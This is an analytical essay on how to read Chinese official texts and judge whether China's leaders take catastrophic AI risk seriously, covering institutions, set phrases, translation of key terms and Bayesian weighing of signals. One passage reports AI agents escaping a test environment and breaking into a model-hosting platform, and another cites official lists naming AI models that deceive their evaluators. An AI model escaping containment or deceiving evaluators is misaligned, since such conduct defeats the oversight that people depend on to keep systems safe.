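# Do China's leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously? How to read the official record

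## The question, the risks and the institutions involved

China and the United States are the two main builders of advanced AI, and some of the people building it think it could end in disaster. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the American developer Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills every human within a decade above 10 per cent, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Whether China's leaders share any of this worry affects what the two governments could agree on. Matt Sheehan argued in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that even narrow technical cooperation on safety requires both sides to recognise a common threat. Outsiders cannot observe what China's leaders think, so they have to infer it from what officials publish and do.

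The evidence is mixed. Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), in which he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. But his first recommendation was to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and spread AI through every industry.

Specialists on Chinese technology policy disagreed about what he meant. In DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi had not previously been known to speak of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. But she doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match its makers' intentions. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected tighter regulation, starting with more testing before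 release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and left open whether it was opportunistic.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Arcesati was asking what the leaders believe, Schaefer what they will do, and Lu how much weight safety now carries among their aims. People in the wider debate also often mean different things by "AI risk" and by "seriously". One camp holds that China is intrinsically less concerned about AI risk and another that it is now "safety-pilled". ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* finds some evidence for each. In August 2024 The Economist popularised a stronger claim, that Xi is an "AI doomer".

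### What "AI risk" covers

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm, whether through misuse or through its own behavior. Much of what Chinese officials call AI risk falls outside that definition.

Misuse means that somebody uses AI for a harmful purpose. AI help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon is clearly a catastrophic risk. Whether a cyberattack qualifies depends on its scale. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals and power stations might qualify, but the theft of a customer database does not.

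Loss of control means that AI systems act outside effective human direction, and it too comes in sizes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. Only a loss that people cannot reverse, or one that does enormous damage first, is a catastrophe. The Chinese word, *shikong*, covers the small cases as well. When the Chinese internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026, they listed "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* recounts. In that company the phrase reads like a fault for engineers to fix. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself rather than just answering questions.)

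Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm and without a system evading its operators. For example, a robot might misjudge a distance and injure a warehouse worker, or a doctor might rely on a fact that a model invented. Most accidents are far from catastrophic, but a similar error in a system that warns of nuclear attack could be.

A threat to the Communist Party's hold on information may frighten its leaders more than anything else about AI, but such threats to political stability are not catastrophic risks in the sense defined above. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six AI risks and put political security first, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). He worried that hostile forces could use models outside Chinese control to spread harmful messages. The same priority affects Chinese developers,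 who must run and submit a battery of tests before they release a model. Sheehan said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that the overwhelming majority of the time goes on political and social content.

Dependence on foreign technology, the danger that another country cuts off chips, software or services, doesn't count either. Chen's list included export restrictions. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has a similar entry accusing "individual countries" of maliciously blocking the global AI supply chain.

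Organisations elsewhere count roughly the same risks as catastrophic. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological harm, and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, monitors models for cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds nuclear and radiological risks and "harmful manipulation", as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports. Of the risks on these lists, manipulation is the closest to the Party's fear for political stability, but the two are only loosely related.

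A single event can fall into more than one of these categories. In July 2026, agents belonging to the American company OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident was an accident, a cyberattack and a small loss of control.

Chinese official terms also cut across the categories. In his July speech, Xi asked for attention to "inherent and secondary risks", an official distinction between flaws within AI systems and their wider effects on society. Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, took "inherent" as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in how models are designed. That may be right, but two months later TC260 listed both models that deceive their evaluators and foreign cut-offs of chips as inherent risks, and AI's escape from human control as a secondary one. Someone worried about "inherent risks" may therefore be thinking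 of deceptive models or American export controls. The word *anquan* adds further ambiguity because it means both "safety" and "security".

### Four steps in taking a risk seriously

A government can mention a risk without believing that it is real, believe that it is real without ranking it above competing goals, and rank it above those goals without committing resources to reducing it.

Suppose the mayor of a riverside town gives a speech about floods every year because the province expects it of all mayors, though she thinks the river is harmless. Then an engineer persuades her that a great flood will come some day. She still puts the new school first because parents are complaining now. After a near miss, she moves the flood wall to the top of the town's plan, ahead of the school. But the wall stays unbuilt because it needs land where her political allies mean to build houses. She gives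 something up for the wall only when she takes the land and loses those allies.

The same gaps appear with AI. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI agreed at a summit in Britain. Sheehan pointed out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making. The officials therefore had reason to sign whether or not they believed the text.

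A November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, shows that an institution can believe a risk is serious without ranking it high. Its researchers rated loss of control over human-level AI as very severe but gave it "medium-low priority" because they thought it unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. This is reasonable, since anyone with a limited budget weighs how likely a harm is as well as how bad. But a sincere official warning about loss of control may therefore tell us little about what its author would do first.

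Development is the goal that usually competes with safety. Chinese scholars and policy advisers like to quote an old Party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." On that view, slowing down is itself dangerous, so a leader could rank security above everything else and still press for faster AI. TC260 makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" in the principles of its 2026 framework, and in the same paragraph calls for work on shared guidelines against catastrophic risks.

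Acting on catastrophic AI risk can mean spending money, delaying products, setting binding limits on companies or making concessions to a rival. There is little evidence so far that China's leaders are willing to do this. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the 2026 framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to how capable a model is, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, had no budget or staff of its own at launch. ChinaTalk describes it as a network of people already employed elsewhere.

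Spending is also unreliable evidence that leaders fear a catastrophe, because a government may fund protective measures for other reasons. China's testing regime for political content requires a great deal of labour from companies, and Sheehan thinks regulators could apply the same system to AI-enabled cyberattacks. That would reduce a catastrophic risk, even though China did not create the system out of fear of catastrophe.

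### Who decides, who drafts and who advises

How strong a warning about AI is as evidence depends on who gave it. China has a Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the Party's ranks above the state's.

| Person or body | Position | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | General secretary of the Party, state president and head of the military | Sets the direction; officials below repeat his wording |
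| Politburo Standing Committee | Seven members, Xi included | Settles the largest questions, in private |
| Politburo | 24 members when elected in 2022, including the Standing Committee | Approves major policy; hears experts at study sessions |
| Central Committee | About 200 full members, who usually meet once a year | Adopts the Party's main policy decisions |
| State Council | The cabinet, headed by the premier | Turns Party decisions into plans and regulations; oversees the ministries |
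| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Internet regulator, both a Party office and a state agency | Writes and enforces binding rules for AI services |
| TC260 | Standards committee working under the CAC's guidance | Drafts technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Foreign ministry | Ministry under the State Council | States China's position to other governments |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and counter-intelligence service, under the State Council | Warns of foreign threats |

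A Party congress formally elects the Central Committee, which elects the Politburo and its Standing Committee, but in practice the people at the top largely choose those below, and the Central Committee ratifies what they have prepared. Its decisions still carry great weight because they commit the whole Party. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, and Xi and other members of the Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials explaining the decision, according to *AI Policy in China*. Statements by individual Standing Committee members matter too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) treated it as news that one of the country's "top seven officials" had warned at Davos in January 2025 against unrestrained competition in AI.

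The CAC has more influence than an ordinary regulator because it also serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi chairs. Sheehan and Scott Singer, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 ranks far lower. Its framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese authorities to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than American authorities would.

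Wording moves both up and down between these levels. "Preventing loss of control" was a principle in the September 2025 version of TC260's framework, ten months before Xi used the phrase about AI. In the 2026 version, TC260 copied verbatim a long clause on early warning, emergency response and human control from Xi's July speech. So when a low-ranking body repeats Xi's formula, that is not independent evidence that officials are worried. A warning that the drafters wrote before any leader had used it is better evidence of what the specialists think, though it cannot show that the leaders agree.

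The foreign ministry mostly relays positions that others have settled. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that on 14 September 2026 the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering" when reporters asked about American calls to slow AI down. The next day, PTI reported that he wanted safeguards strengthened promptly to keep AI from "getting out of control", which is very close to Xi's July sentence. The two statements are compatible, but reading only one would give a lopsided idea of the ministry's position. The Ministry of State Security is a counter-intelligence service, so it can be expected to find foreign enemies among the risks of AI. Sheehan adds that several parts of the state are competing to lead on AI governance, so a document about risk can also be an attempt to gain authority over it.

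Scientists and scholars advise the government and sit on its committees. Sheehan judges that senior academics have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, while company executives have a weaker one. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds, however, that much academic debate has had limited influence on policy. Both can be right, since officials may consult a few well-placed people closely and ignore the rest. Some advisers also help with the drafting. Zhou Bowen, for example, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. He also runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which trains its own AI models.

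Advisers can publish in Party outlets without having the power to make policy. In *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, Zeng Yi warned officials of "catastrophic risks" on 30 September 2026. Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute under the Beijing city government, argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until control over it is assured, but his recommendations are not binding. Alex Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Z.ai has named superintelligence as the company's goal.

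## How official Chinese texts are written and how to read them

Chinese officials do most of their arguing before anything is published. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes an internal channel, *neibu*, where officials can dispute a proposal, from an open channel, *gongkai*, where the Party announces what its leaders have settled. Foreign readers mostly see the open channel, and outsiders know very little about a third, classified one. An official text about AI is therefore weak evidence of what the leaders said to one another, but better evidence of what they want officials to say and do.

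Major documents take a long time to write. Wu Guoguang, who took part in the process in the 1980s, says leaders first pick a drafting team and instruct it. He says the team then researches and writes a draft, other officials send in changes, and a senior body, usually the Politburo, approves the result. According to Wang, the drafters of a Party congress's political report receive several thousand suggested revisions over about a year. Because so many people check the wording, a changed phrase in such a document is rarely an accident.

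### Set phrases

The Party calls an approved official wording a *tifa*, or set phrase. The classic study, *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (Schoenhals 1992), describes the regulation of political language as "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state" (quoted in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*). Whoever sets the wording also limits what subordinates can easily propose. An official who has to describe AI policy as a matter of "development and security" will find it awkward to write a memo arguing for security alone.

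These phrases are mainly for the officials who have to carry out the policy, not for the general public. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, points out that most Chinese people could not say exactly what the "scientific view of development" means.

Wang gives four marks of a set phrase. It expresses a political judgement, and officials repeat it word for word. It comes from a leader or a leading body. It appears in documents that the Party sends to its lower offices. It often joins two aims that are in tension. A good example is the "integrated approach to development and security", which Party leaders resisted before they endorsed it. Under this phrase, officials are supposed to pursue both aims, but it doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

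By these criteria, Xi's phrase "forestall loss of control" may qualify. Its author has the highest possible rank, but a careful reader would also want to see it in a Central Committee decision or a Party congress report.

Small changes in wording can signal large changes in policy. Party leaders used to say that markets played a "fundamental role" in allocating resources. In 2013 they changed this to a "decisive role" to indicate that the state would interfere less. Officials choose such phrases carefully. In 1986, a group working on political reform debated for two days before settling on "building a socialist democracy".

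Once the leaders issue a phrase, officials show their loyalty by repeating it, a practice called *biaotai*. Open opposition is very rare, so disagreement is more likely to show up as silence or as a rival phrase. For example, in 1978 Deng Xiaoping led a break with Mao's judgement that the age was one of "war and revolution", and a Central Committee meeting declared "peace and development" the theme of the times. But some leaders kept disputing this, and the phrase did not appear in a Party congress report until 1987.

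Phrases can also start below the top leadership. Wang thinks Xi's 2016 call for a "world-class military" very likely came from earlier research by air force theorists, who had written of a "world-class air force". "Loss of control" may have spread upward in the same way. TC260's drafters used it before Xi did, though that doesn't prove he took it from them.

### Readouts and full texts

A readout is the official summary of a meeting or speech, published in place of a transcript. Its editors decide what to keep, and a reader cannot tell what they dropped.

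Unusually, the Chinese government released both a readout and a full text of Xi's July 2026 speech. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), starts with the "surging tide" on Shanghai's river, a group photograph and warm applause. Someone with only that version would depend on the ministry's choice of highlights. But even the full text is a script, so it doesn't show how Xi would answer a sceptical question.

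Politburo study sessions are harder to interpret. After the April 2025 session on AI, an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk explained how they work. The meetings last about two hours and consist mostly of a lecture, usually by an academic. Party staff choose the lecturer and help prepare the talk, sometimes through three rehearsals. A professor who lectured in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare. The public then gets a summary of Xi's closing remarks, from which outsiders can't learn whether any Politburo member asked about human extinction or dismissed the idea.

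The contributor noted that both experts who briefed the Politburo on AI, in 2018 and 2025, had spoken publicly about its risks. That is some evidence that Xi is willing to hear about them. But Party planners choose lecturers who will say what he expects, so the lecture probably did not change his mind.

### Reading a text step by step

The first step is to establish who is speaking. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, explains how official statements rank in authority. Statements by individual leaders rank according to the offices they hold. A statement in the government's name outranks one in the foreign ministry's name, which outranks a spokesman's answer to reporters. In the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, editorials and "commentator" articles represent the views of the Central Committee, while ordinary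 signed articles do not.

Wang describes a category in between, the semi-authoritative article, which an influential person publishes under his own name in a Party outlet. Zeng Yi's article in *Study Times* fits this category.

An author's rank matters because the people who sound alarmed are often not the people with authority. Arcesati and Creemers's *Chinese Assessments of AI* discusses four Chinese texts together. The readout of a State Council meeting and the remarks of a vice minister focus on growth and productivity. The gloomiest text, by a professor and a master's student, raises cognitive warfare, crime and mass unemployment.

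The next step is to find the Chinese original, because official translations contain mistakes and reflect translators' choices of wording. People's Daily (2026) printed the Chinese text of the July speech the following day. After the 2025 study session, ChinaTalk's contributor noticed that Xi had called AI a potential "international" public good and that the state news agency Xinhua had mistranslated the word as "global". The contributor thought that, on a cynical reading, "international" left room for China to favour its partners.

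The next step is to compare the text with the last one of the same type. The readout of the 2025 session added language, absent from the 2018 readout, about "unprecedented" risks and about systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi asked for the same three systems in July 2026, so the new part of his message was "loss of control". Differences in wording between a speech to foreign guests and a Party decision may reflect only the difference in audience.

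The position and length of a passage also indicate its importance. In 2025 the idea of orienting AI towards applications moved into the readout's title and opening summary, which suggests it had become more important. Counting words is less reliable. Many foreign analysts observed that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, and concluded that security now mattered more than other policies. Wang objects that a phrase's standing shows in where it came from, whether other leaders adopt it and where it appears in major Party documents, not in how often it appears in a single document. In 2012 an article in *Study Times* had already warned Chinese readers against this kind of counting.

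How to read a text also depends on who the audience is and what the speaker wants from it. The 2025 readout was for Chinese officials, who had to act on it. In July 2026 Xi was addressing foreign delegations and promoting a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai, so he had a reason to sound responsible whatever he believed.

The last step is to see whether lower-level documents follow. This can take years. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 study session. Follow-up means much more when a ministry sets a deadline, a budget or a penalty than when a lower body merely copies the leader's words. In spring 2025, a ChinaTalk contributor judged that the Central Committee's July 2024 call for an AI safety oversight system had not yet produced anything substantial.

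### Translating *anquan*, *kekong* and *shikong*

Official discussion of AI risk relies mostly on three Chinese words. The table shows how Xi used them in the July speech and how the official translators translated them.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 确保安全可控 | ensure that it is safe/secure and controllable | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | safe/secure, reliable, controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |
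| 发展和安全并重 | equal weight for development and safety/security | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | "always under human control" |
| 防范失控的措施 | measures to guard against loss of control | "measures to forestall loss of control" |

In one paragraph of the speech, Xi used *anquan* (安全, safety or security) both for a property that AI should have and for the "national security concept" that he accused other countries of overstretching. The best guide to its meaning is usually the danger named nearby. It means security when the text mentions hackers, borders or secrets, and safety when the text mentions malfunctions or tests. Often the text names no danger, so the translator has to guess.

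The third row of the table matters most for judging Xi's priorities. In Chinese, Xi says that China gives development and *anquan* equal weight. The official English drops this balance, so he seems to be stressing safety alone. Someone who read only the English would think him somewhat more cautious than the Chinese warrants.

*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable", but it doesn't specify who is in control. For an AI agent, it can mean that a person is able to stop it. For a chatbot, it can mean that the company can keep it within the Party's political limits. In industrial policy, the word often appears in the compound *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", which means that foreign suppliers cannot cut China off. An official who calls for "controllable AI" may therefore be asking for more Chinese chips. The phrase in the fourth row, which means that humans must be in control, is much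 clearer.

*Shikong* (失控) literally means "lose control". It can refer to failures of AI systems, large or small, or to an industry that has grown beyond its regulators' control. The surrounding sentence in Xi's speech clarifies the meaning a little. The Chinese reads "the faster the technology develops, the more promptly we must improve" the safeguards, a link that the official English weakens to "With AI advancing at a staggering speed, we must". So Xi tied loss of control to the pace of progress, which fits a worry about advanced AI better than one about everyday faults. But in the same sentence he also asks for the degree of regulation to be gauged precisely, which could as easily be a caution against too much regulation as against too little.

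The line in the speech that is easiest to overread is a question near the beginning: 当机器开始思考,人类如何与之相处? The official English version is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The newsletter Sinocism edited a more literal translation by the AI model Claude and published it as Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It reads "when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?"

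Sinocism's version is closer to the Chinese, which mentions humans as one of the parties and describes machines *beginning* to think. The official version omits both details and makes thinking machines sound already established. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, uses a third wording, about how humans should "coexist" with such machines. "Coexist" is weightier than the Chinese *xiangchu* (相处), which people use for getting along with neighbours or colleagues.

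None of the versions shows that Xi expects machines to become conscious or hostile. The question is the first of four with the same grammatical pattern, and the others concern algorithms, ethics and unequal access to technology. The speechwriters may have wanted a striking opening for the set. In the question about algorithms, the official English has "security" where Sinocism has "safety". "Safety" seems slightly better because nothing in that question suggests an enemy.

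### How well such reading has worked

Godwin and Miller tested the method on military crises, where anyone can check afterwards whether China fought. They collected official statements from the disputes with India in 1961–62 and Vietnam in 1978–79 and from four disputes over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004. They tracked the rank of the speakers and the strength of the threats. A mild threat might warn an opponent that it was "playing with fire", a stronger one that "China's forbearance has limits", and a stronger one still that the opponent would meet "the punishment it deserves".

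In the Vietnamese case, local officials began protesting about border incidents in July 1978. By the autumn the foreign ministry was issuing protests in its own name. On 10 November a *People's Daily* editorial told Vietnam not to "turn a deaf ear to China's warnings", and on 25 December another told it not to complain later that it had received no clear warning. China attacked on 17 February 1979. Someone who knew what such warnings meant could have expected the war, but not its date or where Chinese troops would cross the border.

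The code was a much poorer guide to whether a threat would end in war or peacefully. Godwin and Miller list nine episodes in which China issued such warnings, and by their account China used military force in four: Korea in 1950, India in 1962, the Soviet border in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. The others were the American war in Vietnam in the 1960s and the four Taiwan disputes. In 1999 the warnings over Taiwan were the strongest since the Cold War, but no attack followed. They may have worked as deterrents or been partly bluff, and the statements alone are not enough to show which.

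China may also have used force once without the usual warning, when it seized some of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in January 1974. But it had threatened force over a different island group earlier that month.

This record supports paying attention to rank, since Godwin and Miller found that many of the threatening phrases also appeared in low-level commentary, where they carried little weight. It gives less support to inferences about AI. In a military crisis, China's leaders want a particular opponent to understand and believe them, whereas a general warning about AI isn't aimed at anyone in particular. It is also harder to tell afterwards whether the speaker meant the warning, because no later event will show this as plainly as an invasion does for a military threat.

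Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, tried to predict policy changes without relying on a reader's intuition. They gathered about 1.9 million *People's Daily* articles from 1946 to early 2019, of which about 12 per cent had run on the front page. They trained a neural network on five years of articles at a time to judge, from the text and details such as length, whether each one had run on the front page. Then they tested it on the following quarter's articles. If its performance suddenly rose or fell sharply, the editors had probably changed their priorities, and a change of policy might follow.

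They scored the network with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the articles the network assigned to the front page that had really appeared there. Recall is the share of real front-page articles that it found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Policy Change Index is the absolute difference between two F1 scores, one for articles from the five-year period that were left out of training and one for articles from the new quarter. If F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.60, or rose from 0.60 to 0.75, the index would be 0.15. In early 1993 F1 rose sharply because the newspaper had stopped wavering between economic reformers and conservatives. A broad programme of market reform followed that November.

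The index also jumped before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the economic reforms of 1978 and the slowdown of reform in the mid-2000s. It did not jump before the Cultural Revolution in 1966, which Mao had prepared in secret, or before the economic stimulus of 2008, a response to the global financial crisis. It never picked up the crackdown of 1989 or the pause in reform that followed, because the leaders did not want the subject discussed. Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms.

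Most of these successes are hindsight, however. Chan and Zhong checked the index against events that historians had already judged important, and they chose a five-year window after trying other lengths. The network's numerical representations of words came from the newspaper's text up to 2017, so even the network for the 1950s had a little information from the future. The index has since produced at least one real forecast, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Zhong (2024), in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*, recalls that the index indicated that China would make no substantial concessions in its trade talks with the United States, which collapsed two weeks later.

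If Chinese leaders decided to tighten controls on AI gradually, they would probably prepare officials through the press, and careful readers would have a good chance of noticing. If they acted after a sudden AI disaster, readers might get no more warning than they did in 2008. Readers would probably never see a secret contingency plan.

Simon Leys, a Belgian scholar of China, mocked the craft of reading official texts in a 1990 essay, *The Art of Interpreting Nonexistent Inscriptions Written in Invisible Ink* (ChinaFile). He compared reading Communist prose to "munching rhinoceros sausage". He wrote that the expert must watch "the celebration of anniversaries, the noncelebration of anniversaries, and the celebration of nonanniversaries".

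Leys did argue that a skilled reader can recover facts from even dishonest propaganda, because it has to keep some relation to the truth. His hero was Father Ladany, a Jesuit in Hong Kong who for decades wrote a newsletter on China from official sources alone. Leys advised starting with what a document leaves out. Deng Xiaoping's *Selected Works*, for example, omitted his Stalinist and Maoist statements, and Western admirers who had noticed this might have been less surprised by the massacre of June 1989.

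The joke about anniversaries points to a real weakness, though. If an expert treats a phrase as a signal both when it appears and when it doesn't, nothing can prove the expert wrong. A reader can guard against this by deciding before a speech which words would raise their estimate of the leaders' concern and which omissions would lower it.

### Echoes and chosen quotations

Four weeks after Xi's July speech, *Global Times* opened its article with his four questions. On 20 August the *People's Daily* ran *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), by the policy adviser Xue Lan and a co-author. The article began with the ceremony where Xi had spoken. Neither article is independent evidence of concern, because *biaotai* requires newspapers and advisers to take up such a speech whatever it contains.

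Repetition shows that the system is passing a message on, and a failure to repeat it would be interesting. Later documents are more informative when they add a danger, a test or a duty that Xi did not mention in the speech.

Foreigners can also distort the record by collecting only the quotations that suit them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, keeps a list of encouraging Chinese statements called *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI says openly that the statements are meant to show a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI".

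MIRI's memo quotes Xi accurately but omits so much that someone who read only the memo would think he had given a speech about danger. It quotes him as saying that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The ellipsis replaces the end of one sentence and the start of the next, where Xi asked for AI to develop "for the positive, for good and for humanity" and for oversight to be "precise and effective". The memo also quotes his call to keep AI under human control but stops before his complaint about other countries' use of national security. It omits his first recommendation, which was to seize the opportunity for development.

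The memo also lists very different sources together. Four of its thirteen entries rest on individual scholars, whose views do not bind the government. The entry on Premier Li Qiang cites his call for a global governance framework and mentions no particular risk.

The memo is still useful. One genuine quotation is enough to refute the claim that Chinese officials never talk about losing control of AI, and MIRI has several. The memo also gives dates and footnotes, so a reader can find the originals and apply the steps above. But it doesn't show how common such statements are, because MIRI did not count the speeches in which officials discussed AI without any such warning. Someone could easily compile an equally long list of statements about speed and economic growth.

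### Cheap and costly signals

A signal is weak if a government could send it without giving anything up. Calling for "safe and controllable" AI at an international conference is a weak signal, since it pleases the audience and binds no one. A strong signal is an act or statement that a government indifferent to the risk would be unlikely to make, because it would have to give something up. For example, China might hold back its best model for six months until the developer could show that people could reliably shut it down.

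A statement can also have consequences for the leader who makes it. If Xi told a Party congress that China would accept slower progress in AI for the sake of safety, officials would change their plans and he would have to defend the choice.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much difference this makes. The question to ask about any piece of evidence is how likely it would be if the leaders were serious and how likely if they were not. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a reader begins by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that China's leaders are serious about catastrophic AI risk, in the sense that they would give up something important to reduce it. Then Xi uses a phrase about loss of control. Serious leaders would use it with probability 0.9, and leaders who were not serious would use it with probability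 0.7, because it sounds responsible. The new probability is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36%

So the phrase changes the reader's estimate by only six points. Suppose that, instead of the phrase, the reader sees an act that requires sacrifice, which serious leaders would take with probability 0.4 and others with probability 0.05. The probability that the leaders are serious then rises from 30 to about 77 per cent. The reader can apply the same rule when the phrase or the act does not appear.

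| What the reader observes | Probability if serious | Probability if not | Result, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% |
| No phrase | 0.1 | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| The costly act | 0.4 | 0.05 | 77% |
| No costly act | 0.6 | 0.95 | 21% |

With these numbers, leaving out the phrase would be stronger evidence than saying it, because almost any leader would say it. The lack of a step that requires sacrifice counts only moderately against seriousness, because even serious leaders would often not have taken that particular step.

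If Xi and nine other officials use the phrase in this example, a reader who treats this as ten independent pieces of evidence will raise the probability to 84 per cent. But if the nine would have repeated whatever Xi said, their use of the phrase adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 36 per cent.

Mixed motives also weaken the evidence from a burdensome act. Suppose a strict pre-release test also helps the Party censor chatbots. Leaders with no interest in catastrophic risk might then adopt it with probability 0.3 rather than 0.05. The probability that leaders take the risk seriously drops from 77 per cent to 36, which makes the test no stronger as evidence than the phrase was.

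## What Xi Jinping has said about AI risk

Xi rarely speaks about AI at length. Most of what outsiders know about his view of its dangers comes from six occasions between October 2018 and July 2026. The first four were closed leadership meetings, which the public knows from official summaries and, in one case, from a text published four months later. The last two were public speeches within nine days of each other.

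### "Potential risks", 2018 to 2023

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. According to DigiChina's translation, *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), Xi called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along. He wanted scientists to charge into the "no man's land" beyond the existing frontier and businesses to bring AI into every sector of the economy. He raised risk near the end of his remarks, just after asking for more use of AI in public security and public services. He told officials to strengthen the "analysis and prevention of potential risks", to protect the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". He then gave one sentence to legal, ethical and social issues, asking for research on them and for laws that would keep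 AI's development healthy.

Xi named no particular danger, and by using the word "potential" he placed whatever he had in mind in the future. The lecturer that day was Gao Wen of Peking University. ChinaTalk counts Gao among the experts who have been vocal about risk, but its example is a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do). The paper came out three years after the lecture, so it can't be a reason Party planners chose him.

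The Politburo met in late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and the readout of that meeting was the body's first to promote "general artificial intelligence", according to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. One sentence of the readout told officials to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and value the prevention of risks. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* judged the readout to be the first statement attributed to Xi to include the term AGI. Less than a fortnight later, Xi urged the country to seize AI's opportunities for modernising industry, as Pan reported in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*.

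The most alarming-sounding text from this period is the readout of a meeting of the National Security Commission, a Party body that Xi heads, on 30 May 2023. It was the commission's first meeting under the Central Committee elected the year before, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023). The participants called for efforts to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". They also said that China must prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". A reader who combines the two phrases could conclude that China's leaders are preparing for an AI catastrophe.

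The extreme scenarios were about national security as a whole. The sentence that mentioned AI also covered internet data and "political security", which in Party usage means the Party's own hold on power. The timing encourages readers to link the scenarios to AI, because on the same day hundreds of scientists and executives signed a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Associated Press reported the two events together in *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023).

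The Associated Press also took a sentence from the Beijing Youth Daily about assessing potential risks, safeguarding the people's interests and national security, and ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. Xi had told the Politburo almost exactly the same thing in 2018, so either the commission or the newspaper was repeating an old formula. Either way, the sentence is not evidence that ChatGPT had changed the leaders' minds.

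### The April 2025 study session

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second session on AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had surprised the world with its models that winter. ChinaTalk suspects that DeepSeek's success prompted the session, since a few months of preparation starting in January would end in April. If so, the leaders took up the subject because Chinese AI was doing well rather than because they feared it.

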